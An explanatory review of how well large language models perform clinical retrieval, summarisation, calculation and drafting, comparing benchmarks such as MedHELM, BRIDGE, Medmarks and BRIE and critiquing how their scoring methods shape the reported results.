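# How reliably language models perform different clinical tasks: retrieval, summarisation, calculation and drafting

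## Clinical tasks given to language models, and how each is scored

A large language model (LLM, or "model" for short) is a program trained on text that produces its answer piece by piece. Hospitals have begun to connect such models to the electronic health record (EHR), which holds a patient's free-text notes and structured data such as laboratory values. Staff can then use the same model for very different tasks. *MedHELM* (Bedi, Cui and colleagues, 2025) lists 121 medical tasks, but four broad ones account for most everyday work with a patient's record. Retrieval means finding a stated fact in the record or in the medical literature. Summarisation means condensing a source text. Calculation means applying a formula, scoring rule or count to patient data to get a number or a class. Drafting means producing text that a clinician edits, then signs or sends.

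*Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes an assistant that Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, built into its electronic health record system and runs on its own servers. Over five months in 2025, 1,028 physicians, nurses and students started 14,910 conversations with it. Of these, 36.8% were for retrieving specific information, 26.5% for summarisation, 20.7% for note writing, 11.0% for clinical decision support, and 5.0% for translation, formatting and similar tasks. In an earlier one-month pilot with 28 physicians, a quarter of the conversations were about differential diagnosis. Interest in diagnostic help seems to have faded with routine use, though the pilot's volunteers may simply have been more curious.

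These figures don't list calculation separately, though it does happen. Geriatricians in the pilot asked the assistant for the variables in HEMORR2HAGES, a score for bleeding risk. The model returned the raw data accurately but misinterpreted some of the score's components. A request that looks like retrieval can include a calculation that a usage log will not show.

### One patient, four tasks

An invented patient is 80, weighs 50 kg and has a record hundreds of pages long. Her serum level of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work poorly, is 1.2 mg/dL. She may need enoxaparin, an injected anticoagulant (a drug against blood clots). The kidneys clear enoxaparin from the body, so the right dose depends on how well hers work.

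| Task | What goes in | What comes out | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Her record and the question "What is her latest creatinine?" | "1.2 mg/dL", with a date | The record contains this value and no later one |
| Summarisation | Her notes, or a selection of them | A page on her history | The notes support every statement, and no clinically relevant fact is missing |
| Calculation | Her age, sex, weight and creatinine, and a formula | An estimate of kidney function in mL/min | The number matches what the formula gives for the right inputs |
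| Drafting | Her record and the physician's instructions | A discharge message addressed to her | The physician can send it after reasonable editing, and the version she receives is right |

The tasks also differ in how easily a user can notice an error. A wrong creatinine value is easy to catch if the answer links to its source, as answers in the Brussels system do. A false "no record of earlier bleeding" is much harder to catch because there is no source to link to. Someone would have to check it by reading the record, which is the work the model was meant to save.

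Summaries have the same weakness to a greater degree, because the typical reader has not read the source. Users in the Brussels pilot reported one hallucination, meaning a statement that nothing in the source supports. It was a remark that palliative care was under consideration, and the attending physician spotted it because they already knew the patient. The remark was true, but nobody had written it down.

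A wrong calculation looks just like a right one, so only someone who repeats the sum, such as a pharmacist, will find the mistake. A mistake could change our patient's enoxaparin dose, because physicians adjust it at around 30 mL/min and the patient's estimated kidney function is close to that. A clinician must sign any draft, but how well this check works depends on how carefully they read it. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) point out in *First, do NOHARM* that high accuracy can increase automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough.

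A hospital also cannot rely on users to report what they notice. In routine use, Brussels staff rated fewer than 1% of the assistant's answers, giving 90 positive and 100 negative ratings. Griot and colleagues conclude that such feedback is not enough on its own to supervise a live system.

Summarisation and drafting overlap, since a discharge message also condenses a record. We cover fidelity to the source under summarisation, for example whether our patient's notes support a message telling her that her kidney function is stable. Drafting covers what clinicians do with the proposed text, such as whether the physician sent that sentence, corrected it, or missed that it was wrong.

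### How a model produces an answer

A language model takes in text, calculates which token (a word or fragment of a word) is most likely to come next, adds it, and repeats. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction* gives the example of "Mary had a little", which a model will very likely continue with "lamb". Developers then train the model further so that its continuations answer questions and follow instructions. Many systems choose partly at random among the likely tokens, so the same question can yield different answers. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness.

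Our patient's record was presumably not in the training text, so any part of it the model uses must fit in the context window. The window is all the text the model can refer to while it produces a response, including the response itself. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares it to a working memory. Windows have grown to a million tokens in the company's newest models, according to its *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, which equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. A million tokens would therefore hold about 2,500 pages.

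A hospital system may use far less than that. In Brussels, the software selects up to 20 documents from the hospital's own record, with a limit of 50,000 characters, or perhaps 25 pages. It adds basic data such as allergies and medications and, if the user wishes, up to ten recent documents from other institutions. The model cannot use an old note that is left out of the selection. Pilot users complained that the assistant omitted pathology results; in one case, faulty indexing had kept the results from reaching the window.

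In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches documents and gives the passages it finds to the model, which answers from them. For medical literature, the model in the Brussels assistant writes a search query, a search engine returns a list of documents, and a second call to the model picks the three most promising by name. The software then places those three in the context window, and the model answers from them. A failure at any step spoils the answer, though the text may read just as well.

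Tool use means letting the model call a calculator, run code or query a database instead of producing the answer itself. The model writes a call in a fixed format, and ordinary software executes it and returns the result to the context window. The Brussels literature search is a tool call, so RAG and tool use overlap. For our patient, a calculator removes arithmetic errors, but the model can still choose the wrong inputs, such as last year's creatinine.

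### Scoring methods

**Exact match** counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference answer. If the reference is "1.2 mg/dL", then "1.3 mg/dL" scores zero, and so does "1.20 mg/dL" if the comparison is character by character. The method suits multiple-choice questions and single values. For some medical calculations, Bedi and colleagues accept any result within a set tolerance, which is sensible where rounding can differ.

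**Precision, recall and F1** suit answers with several items. Suppose four sentences in our patient's notes are relevant to her kidney function, and the model returns five sentences, three of them right. Precision, the share of returned items that are right, is 3/5 or 0.60. Recall, the share of right items that the model returned, is 3/4 or 0.75. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two figures, so a model that returns the whole record does not get a good F1.

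**Text-overlap scores** compare the wording of an output with that of a reference text. ROUGE-L, a common variant, finds the longest series of words that both contain in the same order. Suppose the reference is "Do not give enoxaparin at the full dose". The output "Give enoxaparin at the full dose" dangerously reverses the instruction but shares six words with it in order, so precision is 6/6, recall is 6/8 and the score is 0.86. The safer output "She needs a reduced amount of the anticoagulant" shares one word and scores 0.13. Newer measures such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of the words, which gives credit for paraphrase, but they still measure resemblance to a reference, not whether a statement is true.

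Test organisers still use these scores widely, often beside stricter ones. In ArchEHR-QA 2026, a competition on answering patients' questions from clinical notes, systems must first identify the smallest set of sentences in a note that supports an answer, then write an answer of at most 75 words. According to *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026), the organisers score the choice of sentences with F1 and the written answer with ROUGE, BERTScore and several related measures. *HealthNLP_Retrievers at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) reports that the overall score for the written answer is the plain average of six such measures. Scores on the two steps are therefore not directly comparable.

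In **human rating**, clinicians read the output and grade it, preferably on a fixed form. One such form, the PDSQI-9, covers nine qualities of a summary. A rater might score our patient's summary high for organisation but low for thoroughness because it omits an old stomach bleed. Rating is slow, taking around ten minutes per summary according to figures in *Artificial Authority*, a review of models as judges in healthcare. Raters also disagree, and *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* describes overall quality ratings as too noisy for improving a model's factual accuracy.

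**An LLM jury** replaces the clinicians with several models that grade free text against written criteria. Bedi and colleagues use three judges, each grading accuracy, completeness and clarity from 1 to 5, and average the nine grades. If our patient's summary gets 4, 4 and 3 for accuracy, 3, 3 and 4 for completeness, and 5 from every judge for clarity, its score is 4.0. Without clarity, it would be 3.5. Including clarity tends to raise scores because models nearly always write clearly. In *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM* (2026), the journal version of the same work, the judges' average grades ranged from 4.74 to 4.97 for clarity, but only from 3.39 to 3.82 for completeness.

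Bedi and colleagues measured how well a jury of language models agreed with clinicians, using the intraclass correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect agreement. The coefficient was 0.47 between the jury and clinicians and 0.43 among clinicians. But the comparison used only 56 texts, and the interval around the jury's figure runs from 0.10 to 0.69. On the clinical notes alone, the jury's figure was 0.31 and the clinicians' was 0.46, with intervals so wide that the order could easily be the reverse. This is weak evidence for treating a jury as equal to a clinician. *Artificial Authority* reports higher agreement, 0.82, for a single model judge that used the PDSQI-9 form and took 22 seconds per summary. The texts were different, so the two results are not directly comparable, though a detailed form may well help.

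**Counting atomic claims** means splitting a text into the smallest statements that can be checked separately as true or false. "She is 80 and takes aspirin" contains two. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) automates this. A model splits both the summary and the patient's notes into short statements, a search finds the statements in the notes most relevant to each claim in the summary, and a model then labels the claim supported, not supported or not addressed. In one example, a summary for a 77-year-old man with a bile duct infection, 27 of 30 claims were supported. The summary gave worsening septic shock as the reason for his breathing tube, but according to the notes it was for a procedure, so this claim is an inaccuracy, meaning that it contradicts the source. The other two claims, a history of heart muscle disease and vomiting on arrival, had no counterpart in the statements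 the search found. They therefore count as hallucinations, though the search may have missed support elsewhere in the notes. Hallucinations and inaccuracies together are unsupported claims, here 3 in 30, or 10%.

Such percentages need careful interpretation because they depend partly on how finely a text is split into facts. *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* notes that models differ by a factor of up to 2.6 in how many facts they extract per sentence. A finer split can lower the error rate of an unchanged text. An omission, a clinically relevant fact that the output leaves out, produces no claim to check, so finding one requires a separate list of what the summary should contain. The clinicians' judgements used as the standard also vary. Clinicians agreed on 88.5% of the claims from model-written summaries, but on only 34% of those that at least one of them had judged "not supported". Part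 of that drop is expected because choosing claims this way selects for disagreement, but these are also the claims that matter most.

### Three meanings of "reliable"

People who call a model reliable often mean that it is right on average, which is what most published scores measure. When a test covers several tasks, the headline score is usually the macro-average, the mean of the task scores with each task counted equally. A model that scores 0.95 on retrieval and 0.35 on calculation has a macro-average of 0.65, which is far from its score on either task.

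Reliability can also mean getting the same result when a task is repeated. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) run each task several times, compute (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and average the scores over tasks. With five runs, a task scores 1 if all succeed or all fail, and 0.36 if four succeed. Consistency was low across 15 models on two non-medical tests, even with the temperature set to zero for models that had that setting.

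A model's average score can stay steady across repeated runs while its scores on individual questions change. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) reports five identical runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on two sets of clinical questions. The overall F1 had a standard deviation of at most 0.4 points, yet the score differed between runs on roughly 15 to 30% of the questions. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) examined the orders that models place in a simulated record system. Across five identical runs at a temperature of 0.7, a small open model produced differing sets of orders on all 43 tasks in which it ordered anything. In 28 of them, a coded value, a dose or the substance to be measured changed. The test marked 22 of the 43 tasks as "fail" in every run, so its results did not reflect the differences. The models were small and compressed, and the study shows that such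 variation exists but not how common it is in the systems hospitals buy.

The third meaning of "reliable" is "rarely wrong in a harmful way", and here an average can mislead. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall score because a system that behaved safely 99% of the time and caused a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a good average. To measure potential harm directly, Wu and colleagues had specialists rate 4,249 possible actions in 100 real consultation cases, then checked which of these actions 20 models and four clinical RAG tools recommended. Depending on the system, following the advice could have done severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. To capture harm in one figure, they weight each error by its severity before computing precision and recall, so failing to advise a lower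 dose of enoxaparin for a patient with weak kidneys lowers a system's score more than suggesting an unnecessary blood test.

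## What evaluations by task category show

MedHELM is a test suite from Stanford University that scores language models on many kinds of hospital work, from diagnosis to billing. According to *Holistic evaluation of large language models for medical tasks with MedHELM*, models do best at communicating with patients and writing notes, and worst at administration. Bedi and colleagues write that this pattern matters for deciding where to deploy models. Part of the pattern reflects real differences in ability, but much of it comes from the scoring methods and a few very hard tests.

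### How the Stanford team built MedHELM

The team began with tasks from an earlier review of medical evaluations and, with one clinician's help, grouped 98 of them into 21 subcategories and five categories. Then 29 clinicians from 14 specialties placed each subcategory in a category, and 96.7% of their placements matched the team's. The clinicians rated the list's coverage at 4.21 out of 5 and made 107 comments, after which the team expanded the list to 22 subcategories and 121 tasks. Clinicians therefore recognise the categories, but the survey did not cover whether the tests in each one represent the work.

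The tests are 37 benchmarks, each a fixed set of cases with a scoring rule. Nineteen already existed, five adapt existing datasets, and 13 are new. Most have between 100 and 1,000 cases; the smallest has 67. Fourteen use private data, which keeps the cases out of training data. Within each benchmark, every model gets the same prompt and runs at temperature zero. The nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, date from 2024 and early 2025.

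The categories group tasks by their purpose rather than by the operation the model performs. Summarising a patient's asthma care plan counts as decision support because the summary informs treatment. Calculation also falls under decision support, and note generation mixes summarisation with drafting. Retrieval appears in several categories. In one administration task, for example, the model reads a note and answers whether the patient had acute kidney injury on admission. So none of the five category scores measures retrieval, summarisation, calculation or drafting alone.

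### Scores by category and by benchmark

Bedi and colleagues report the ranges below for the nine models. The means are calculated from their heat map, which shows each model's score on each benchmark.

| Category | Benchmarks (graded by LLM jury) | Range across models | Mean | Lowest benchmark and its mean | Category mean without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient communication | 8 (5) | 0.76–0.89 | 0.82 | A check on patient messages, 0.71 | 0.84 |
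| Note generation | 6 (6) | 0.74–0.85 | 0.80 | Discharge texts, 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Research assistance | 6 (0) | 0.65–0.75 | 0.69 | EHRSQL, 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Decision support | 12 (2) | 0.63–0.77 | 0.69 | MedCalc-Bench, 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Administration | 5 (0) | 0.53–0.63 | 0.60 | Billing codes, 0.27 | 0.68 |

Models score far lower on three benchmarks than on the rest. They score 0.11 to 0.35 on MedCalc-Bench, where they compute medical values from patient notes, and 0.07 to 0.32 on EHRSQL, where they turn a question into a database query that must return the right result. On the third, which involves assigning billing codes to a discharge summary, they score 0.19 to 0.35. Scores are highest on NoteExtract, at 0.92 to 0.99. The task is to rearrange a health worker's free-text care plan into a set format, not to search for facts as the name suggests, and the model is given all the material it needs.

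Each of the three hard benchmarks lowers the mean of a different category. The effect is largest for research assistance, where excluding EHRSQL raises the mean from 0.69 to 0.80, the same as for note generation. The finding that models are better at writing notes than at helping with research therefore depends on one task in six, and a hospital that doesn't need database queries could ignore that difference.

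Scores also vary more within categories than between them. The category means differ by at most 0.22, but within decision support the benchmark means range from 0.21 for calculation to 0.88 for detecting whether a note documents monitoring for side effects of ADHD drugs. Administration includes two tasks that look nearly identical, yet models score 0.78 to 0.91 on deciding whether a patient qualifies for a particular clinic and 0.36 to 0.61 on deciding whether a note supports referral to an ear, nose and throat specialist.

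Fifteen of the 22 subcategories have only one benchmark, which Bedi and colleagues list as a limitation. One of these is "Scheduling resources and staff", where the model reads palliative care notes and decides whether the patient is eligible for a hospice. This task involves no scheduling, so a low score for administration is weak evidence of whether a model could run a clinic's calendar.

Adding benchmarks can also shift a category's scores. The preprint by Bedi and colleagues used ten benchmarks for decision support and reported scores from 0.61 to 0.76. The journal version added two benchmarks, and the range for the same models became 0.63 to 0.77. The shift is small, but it would matter when comparing two models on the second decimal.

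### How much of the gap comes from the scoring

An LLM jury grades all six note generation benchmarks. Of the five administration benchmarks, four use exact match and one uses F1. The difference of 0.20 between the two categories' means could therefore come from the type of task or the scoring method.

A rough comparison from the heat map shows that the 13 jury-graded benchmarks average 0.81 across all categories, while the other 24 average 0.68. Within decision support, the two jury-graded benchmarks average 0.79 and the other ten average 0.67. In patient communication, however, the averages are 0.83 and 0.80, so jury grading does not always produce much higher scores. The exact-match tasks in that category are short classification questions about notes and messages, which are probably easy. Difficulty and scoring method both affect scores, and 37 benchmarks are too few to separate their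 effects cleanly.

We can at least estimate one part of the effect, which is how much high clarity grades raise the scores. Averaged over the three judges, the grades are 4.2 for accuracy, 3.7 for completeness and 4.9 for clarity. If the scale from 1 to 5 maps evenly onto 0 to 1, as the scores in the heat map suggest, the average is 0.81 for all three criteria and 0.73 for accuracy and completeness alone. Including clarity therefore adds about 0.08, or two-fifths of the gap between note generation and administration. These grades cover all the jury's benchmarks, so the figure for notes alone may differ somewhat.

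NoteExtract, the benchmark with the highest score in the suite, is graded even more leniently. It has no reference answers, and here the team replaced completeness, the criterion the jury grades most strictly, with "structure", meaning whether the output follows the requested format. A model that left out a line of the care plan might therefore lose few points.

The lowest score a model is likely to get also differs between scoring methods. Random guessing on a yes-or-no question earns 0.50 on average, and the nine models scored only 0.47 to 0.60 on the question about kidney injury and similar ones. Their scores for billing codes were lower, at 0.19 to 0.35, but reflect more skill, because random guessing would not get a quarter of the codes right. A jury rarely gives a 1 to readable text on the right subject. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, got 9% of the calculations and none of the database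 queries right, but the jury gave its visit notes 4.26 out of 5.

Exact match can also mislead in the other direction. Phi-3.5-mini, another small model, scored exactly zero on 1,000 cases in which it had to mark an answer as factual or hallucinated with a 0 or a 1. Random guessing would get about half of these right, so the model most likely failed to answer in the required form. On EHRSHOT, where models predict whether an event will happen to a patient, GPT-4o mini scored 0.91 while DeepSeek R1, joint first in the overall ranking, scored 0.22. If the events are rare, a model that nearly always answers "no" will score very well without any skill at prediction.

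#### The evidence for the jury

Bedi and colleagues defend the jury by arguing that text-overlap scores cannot detect a medical error and that clinicians are too scarce to grade thousands of outputs. They also found that the jury's ratings agreed with clinicians' ratings slightly better than the clinicians' ratings agreed with one another. When they tried seven compositions of the jury, the same models ranked at the top and bottom on nearly every benchmark.

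The comparison with clinicians covers only two of the 13 jury-graded benchmarks, one on patients' questions and one on visit notes. The jury agreed well with clinicians on the questions. On the notes it agreed with them less than ROUGE-L did (0.31 against 0.45), though with so few texts the difference may be due to chance. Even so, the claim that models write good notes depends on the jury more than any other claim in the paper, and the team collected no clinician ratings for the other five note benchmarks. The three judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, are also among the nine models evaluated, so they graded their own outputs.

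In one benchmark, some reference summaries of radiology reports contain facts from the patient's record that the models never received. In a second check, Bedi and colleagues found that the jury gave similar scores whether the reference was flawed or sound. They take this as a sign of robustness, and they may be right, since they tell the judges to use the reference only when needed. But judges who paid little attention to any reference and mostly rewarded plausible text would also give similar scores.

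The defence works well for ranking models, because the same judges score all nine on the same cases and a lenient jury would raise every model's scores. MedHELM's headline figure, the win rate, uses only comparisons of this kind. It is the share of head-to-head contests, benchmark by benchmark, that a model wins. The defence does not extend to comparing 0.80 for notes with 0.60 for administration, because that requires the two scales to mean the same thing, and none of the team's checks addresses that. MedHELM lists gaps in the training data, the complexity of the tasks and unfamiliar kinds of data as possible causes of the weak results in administration, but not the scoring method.

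### The same skills in two other test suites

If the order of categories reflected only the models' abilities, other suites should find something similar. Wu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *BRIDGE*, tested 52 models on 87 tasks in nine languages, using text from patient records, case reports and online consultations. Several of the models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are also in MedHELM. BRIDGE sorts its tasks by what the model does with the text. Without worked examples in the prompt, the best score that any model reached was, out of 100:

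- 87.6 for inference (deciding whether one statement follows from another)
- 69.5 for classification
- 48.1 for judging whether two texts mean the same
- 46.2 for marking terms such as drugs and symptoms
- 34.7 for summarisation
- 30.6 for extracting events
- 18.4 for answering questions in free text
- 9.9 for assigning standard medical codes

In BRIDGE, writing ranks near the bottom and picking a label ranks at the top, almost the reverse of MedHELM. Wu, Gu and colleagues conclude that models face significant challenges in generating clinical text, but this is as doubtful as the opposite conclusion from MedHELM. Much the same models score about 0.8 for summaries and notes from MedHELM's jury and at most 0.35 in BRIDGE, so the two conclusions cannot both be right. BRIDGE's low scores for free text probably come from scoring by text overlap.

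Adding five worked examples to the prompt improved the scores of 51 of the 52 models and raised the best overall score from 44.2 to 55.5. The gains were large for extracting terms and events, where examples show the annotators' conventions. Without examples, a model may identify every symptom in a note and still lose marks because the prompt doesn't show whether the annotators wanted "severe chest pain" or just "chest pain". Low extraction scores without examples therefore partly reflect how well the prompt explains the task, which a hospital can improve.

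Medical coding scores stayed low, at around 15 even when models were given examples. This is one of the few results on which MedHELM and BRIDGE agree, and both require the model to produce the codes itself. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) reports average scores of 0.53 to 0.78 on questions about medical codes, depending on difficulty, but its models choose from listed answers. So models seem to know a fair amount about codes but still fail to write down the right set for a patient, which is what a billing department needs.

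Medmarks has 30 benchmarks, all with open data, and covers 61 models up to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Warner and colleagues object that others cannot repeat MedHELM because it relies on restricted data. The objection is strongest for administration, where four of the five benchmarks are private and the fifth requires approval. Bedi and colleagues answer that privacy keeps the tests out of training data, and they offer to run other people's models on the private cases. Both points are valid, but outsiders still cannot easily examine administration, the weakest category.

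Warner and colleagues publish separate rankings for tasks with checkable answers and free-text tasks that models grade. This reveals differences that a single combined ranking would have hidden. Gemini 3 Pro came first of all the models on checkable tasks but eighth of the 12 also ranked on free text, while GPT-5.2 rose from fifth to first. Some of the difference may come from bias in the models used as judges, since GPT-5 mini was a judge on nearly every panel and two OpenAI models lead the free-text ranking. However, Gemini 3 Pro came eighth even though a Gemini model was the second judge on many of the benchmarks.

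The checkable half of Medmarks also offers a fairer comparison between tasks than MedHELM's categories do, because no jury is involved. Averaged over all the models, scores were:

| Task | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Answering questions about long patient documents (LongHealth) | 0.80–0.83 |
| Medical licensing questions (MedQA) | 0.78 |
| Medical calculation without a calculator (MedCalc-Bench) | 0.44 |
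| Expert-level exam questions (MedXpertQA) | 0.24 |

Models scored nearly 0.40 higher on looking up facts than on calculating with them. Guessing earns some marks on multiple-choice questions and almost none on calculations, but it cannot account for a gap that large. The contrast between retrieval and calculation is therefore much better supported than the one between note writing and administration. The table also shows that difficulty matters a great deal within a single format, since scores on expert-level and licensing questions differ by 0.54.

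Warner and colleagues had to adjust their methods to score even checkable answers fairly. In early trials, their grader marked correct answers as wrong because of formatting. Small models had the most formatting problems, but GPT-5.1 also sometimes wrote a paragraph when the prompt called for a brief answer. The team built a grader that accepts the letter, the text of the answer, or both. They also shuffled the order of the options, which changed some models' scores. On one small benchmark, Grok 4's score varied by 0.11 when the order changed, compared with 0.02 when it stayed the same.

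### Diagnosis stage by stage

Diagnosis shows how much performance can vary within a single subcategory. If our 80-year-old patient's creatinine is rising, a physician first lists the possible causes, such as dehydration, a drug or a blocked urinary tract. Tests then narrow this list, called the differential diagnosis, to a final diagnosis, and treatment follows. In MedHELM, the whole process up to the final diagnosis would fall under "supporting diagnostic decisions".

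Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested each stage of a clinical case separately. They gave 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, a set of 29 published teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models took each case in order, from the differential diagnosis to tests, final diagnosis and management. Each model worked through every case three times, and medical students compared the answers with the manual's key.

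The models were far better at reaching a final diagnosis than at producing the initial differential diagnosis. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group behind the study, reports that all of them reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time once they had all the relevant information. For the differential diagnosis, the failure rate often exceeded 80%. Rao and colleagues say this is because models settle on a single answer too early, where a clinician would keep several possibilities open. They conclude that models are not ready for unsupervised use with patients.

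The 80% figure depends on strict scoring, in which a question counted as failed unless the model included every correct option and no incorrect one. Suppose a model judges each of a question's ten options correctly 85% of the time. If its errors are independent, it gets the entire question right with a probability of 0.85 to the tenth power, or about 0.20. It therefore fails about 80% of such questions while judging 85% of the options correctly. Final diagnosis questions usually have only one correct answer, so they avoid this penalty.

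Other figures in the study fit this explanation. Every model's overall accuracy was between 0.81 and 0.90, which would be hard to reach if the models were failing a whole stage as badly as the 80% suggests. In the statistical analysis, accuracy was 0.21 lower on the differential than on the final diagnosis. That gap is substantial and appeared across developers and generations of models, so the weakness is probably real, but it is much smaller than a comparison of 80% failure with 90% success implies. The failure rate also doesn't show whether a model listed too few possibilities or too many. Only listing too few would support the idea that the model settles too early. For our patient, a missing cause may go untreated, while an extra one may lead to an unnecessary test.

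Rao and colleagues also propose a summary score meant to reward balanced performance. They plot a model's accuracy on five types of question along the spokes of a wheel and measure the area the points enclose. Models score between 0.64 and 0.78, a wider spread than for plain accuracy. Most of the extra spread comes from squaring, because a model with the same accuracy r on every spoke scores r². Accuracies of 0.81 and 0.90, for example, become 0.66 and 0.81. The two measures rank the models almost identically, with a correlation of 0.98.

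The set-up probably understates what current systems can do, because the researchers left optional reasoning settings off and gave the models no search, guidelines or calculators. But the cases are public, so the models may have seen them in training, which would raise their scores. The study did not include clinicians for comparison, so we don't know how many physicians would select exactly the right options on the same questions. Given the marking rule, the number may not be high.

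### Whether the order holds for newer models

Newer models have overtaken the nine in the MedHELM paper on the project's public leaderboard. According to Good Judgment Open's *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first* (2026), a forecasting question posed by the drug company Roche, GPT-5 led on 5 February 2026 with a win rate of 0.703, just ahead of o4-mini with 0.697. Win rates only compare models with each other, so they cannot show whether performance on administrative tasks has caught up with performance on note writing. If every model doubled its score on billing codes, the win rates could stay the same.

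Results for single benchmarks are a little more informative. Stanford's AIMS group has published item-by-item data from a later MedHELM release with 13 models. Its *MedHELM MedQA* marks the licensing questions as saturated, meaning they no longer separate good models from better ones, while its *MedHELM EHRSQL* marks the database queries as not saturated. The earlier contrast between answering exam questions and producing an exact query thus seems to have persisted through at least one change of models.

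Calculation scores have risen more. Models in Medmarks, many of them small, averaged 0.44 on MedCalc-Bench, while the best of the nine models in the MedHELM paper scored 0.35. Better models are one likely reason. Different prompts may be another, since Warner and colleagues often told models to reason step by step before answering. Models in Medmarks still scored much lower on calculation than on looking up facts.

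None of these releases gives category scores for the newest models, so it is unknown whether MedHELM's ranking of the five categories still holds. A hospital choosing a model would learn more from the scores on the two or three benchmarks closest to its intended use, and from how those benchmarks are scored.

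## Retrieval: finding facts in records and in the literature

Looking up a fact is easy for a language model when a test provides a few prepared documents. It is harder in a hospital record, where software must first find the right pages among hundreds, many of which repeat one another. Current models rarely invent facts when they search such records, but they leave out many.

The clearest evidence comes from *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026). It describes BRIE, a set of 508 questions about 68 Stanford patients with a median of 400 notes each. A language model wrote questions that a physician might ask when admitting each patient, and drew reference answers from earlier notes. Physicians checked both. The main score is fact recall, the share of facts in the reference answer that also appear in the model's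 answer. Claude Opus 4.7 scored highest, at 0.78. GPT-5.4 scored 0.72, slightly below three open models at about 0.74. In a sample of answers to 50 questions, the record supported 99.2% of the facts the models gave. So if our 80-year-old patient's notes held nine relevant facts about bleeding, the best model would typically report seven and make up nothing.

The recall figures somewhat understate how well the systems did. Physicians found at least one other valid interpretation for 87 of 100 sampled questions, and scoring each answer against the interpretation that suited it best raised recall by 0.12 on average. Part of that rise is automatic, since taking the highest of several scores can't lower recall. The score also counts every fact equally, so omitting a minor detail lowers it as much as omitting a major bleed. Even with the more generous scoring, Cahoon and colleagues found omissions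 in the best systems.

### From the record to the answer

A search tool can only find what it has loaded. Duke Health built a search tool called Scout for its own staff. According to Gao, Balu and colleagues in *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, it loads notes, imaging and pathology reports, vital signs, laboratory values, medication orders, vaccinations and allergies. This list doesn't include scanned letters, so if our patient's stomach bleed appears only in a scanned letter from another hospital, someone has to upload the letter before Scout can find the bleed.

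Many systems fill the context window with the most recent notes. In BRIE, 63 questions depended on a fact more than 180,000 tokens back, or roughly 450 pages. With a limit of 180,000 tokens, recall was 0.25 lower on these questions. GPT-5.4 could not describe how physicians had managed one patient's first episode of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, because the note was outside its window. One summary tool, covered in the next section, read only 5.8% of the notes.

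The alternative is to split the notes into passages and rank them against the question. *Investigating LLM Capabilities on Long Context Comprehension for Clinical Question Answering* (AlMannaa, Tseriotou and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design, which cuts notes into passages of 512 tokens, a little over a page, and runs two searches. The keyword search ranks passages higher if they share words with the question, especially rare words. The semantic search converts the question and the passages into lists of numbers and compares them, so it can match similar meanings expressed in different words. If the question is about bleeding and the note says "melaena", a term for the black stools that a stomach bleed causes, only the semantic search has much chance of finding it.

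The software then merges the two rankings. A passage gets 1/(k + rank) from each list, where k is a constant, and its score is the sum. With k = 60, a passage that comes third on both lists scores 2/63, or 0.0317. It ranks above a passage that comes first on one list and tenth on the other, which scores 1/61 + 1/70, or 0.0307. Another model compares the leading passages with the question in more detail and reorders them. The software then puts the selected passages in date order for the main model. A relevant passage can still rank just below the cut-off, and splitting the record in the wrong place can separate a laboratory value from its date.

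In BRIE, semantic search matched or beat loading the most recent notes, while the models processed 69% fewer tokens. The weakest model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, benefited most, with its recall rising by 0.18. Keyword search alone gave mixed results. Agentic retrieval, in which the model runs repeated searches of its own, did no better than a single semantic search and lowered the recall of Claude Opus 4.7 by 0.08 compared with loading recent notes. However, the agent could only search by keyword, so the result may not apply to agents with better tools.

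Searching for relevant passages works less well than using the full record when a question is about change over time. AlMannaa and colleagues compared the two approaches on 185 questions that required several long notes. For questions about the order of events or changes between visits, the full record gave the better answer in 54% of cases and the retrieved passages in 37%. For questions about a patient's status or discharge instructions, the passages gave the better answer in 62% of cases and the full record in 28%. The study was small and used older open models, but the pattern makes sense, because a few passages are enough to establish that our patient takes aspirin but not to follow her kidney function over six years.

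#### Reading what the search has found

A model can also fail to use the right page even when it is in the context window. Xiang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested this with *ObGynLongBench*, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about decisions during 976 pregnancies. They gave 17 models each question with only the relevant evidence, then with the whole record up to the day of the decision. Every model did worse with the whole record, by 8 to 23 percentage points. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, fell from 79.1% to 68.7% correct. Its error rate therefore rose from 21% to 31%, so roughly a third of its errors with the whole record came from locating and using evidence, and the rest came from the decision itself.

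These records averaged about 31,000 tokens, so most fitted easily in the models' context windows. Accuracy still fell as records got longer, and all four commercial models scored lowest on questions whose evidence was spread over the pregnancy. Xiang and colleagues tested mostly small, fast models, and larger ones may lose less accuracy.

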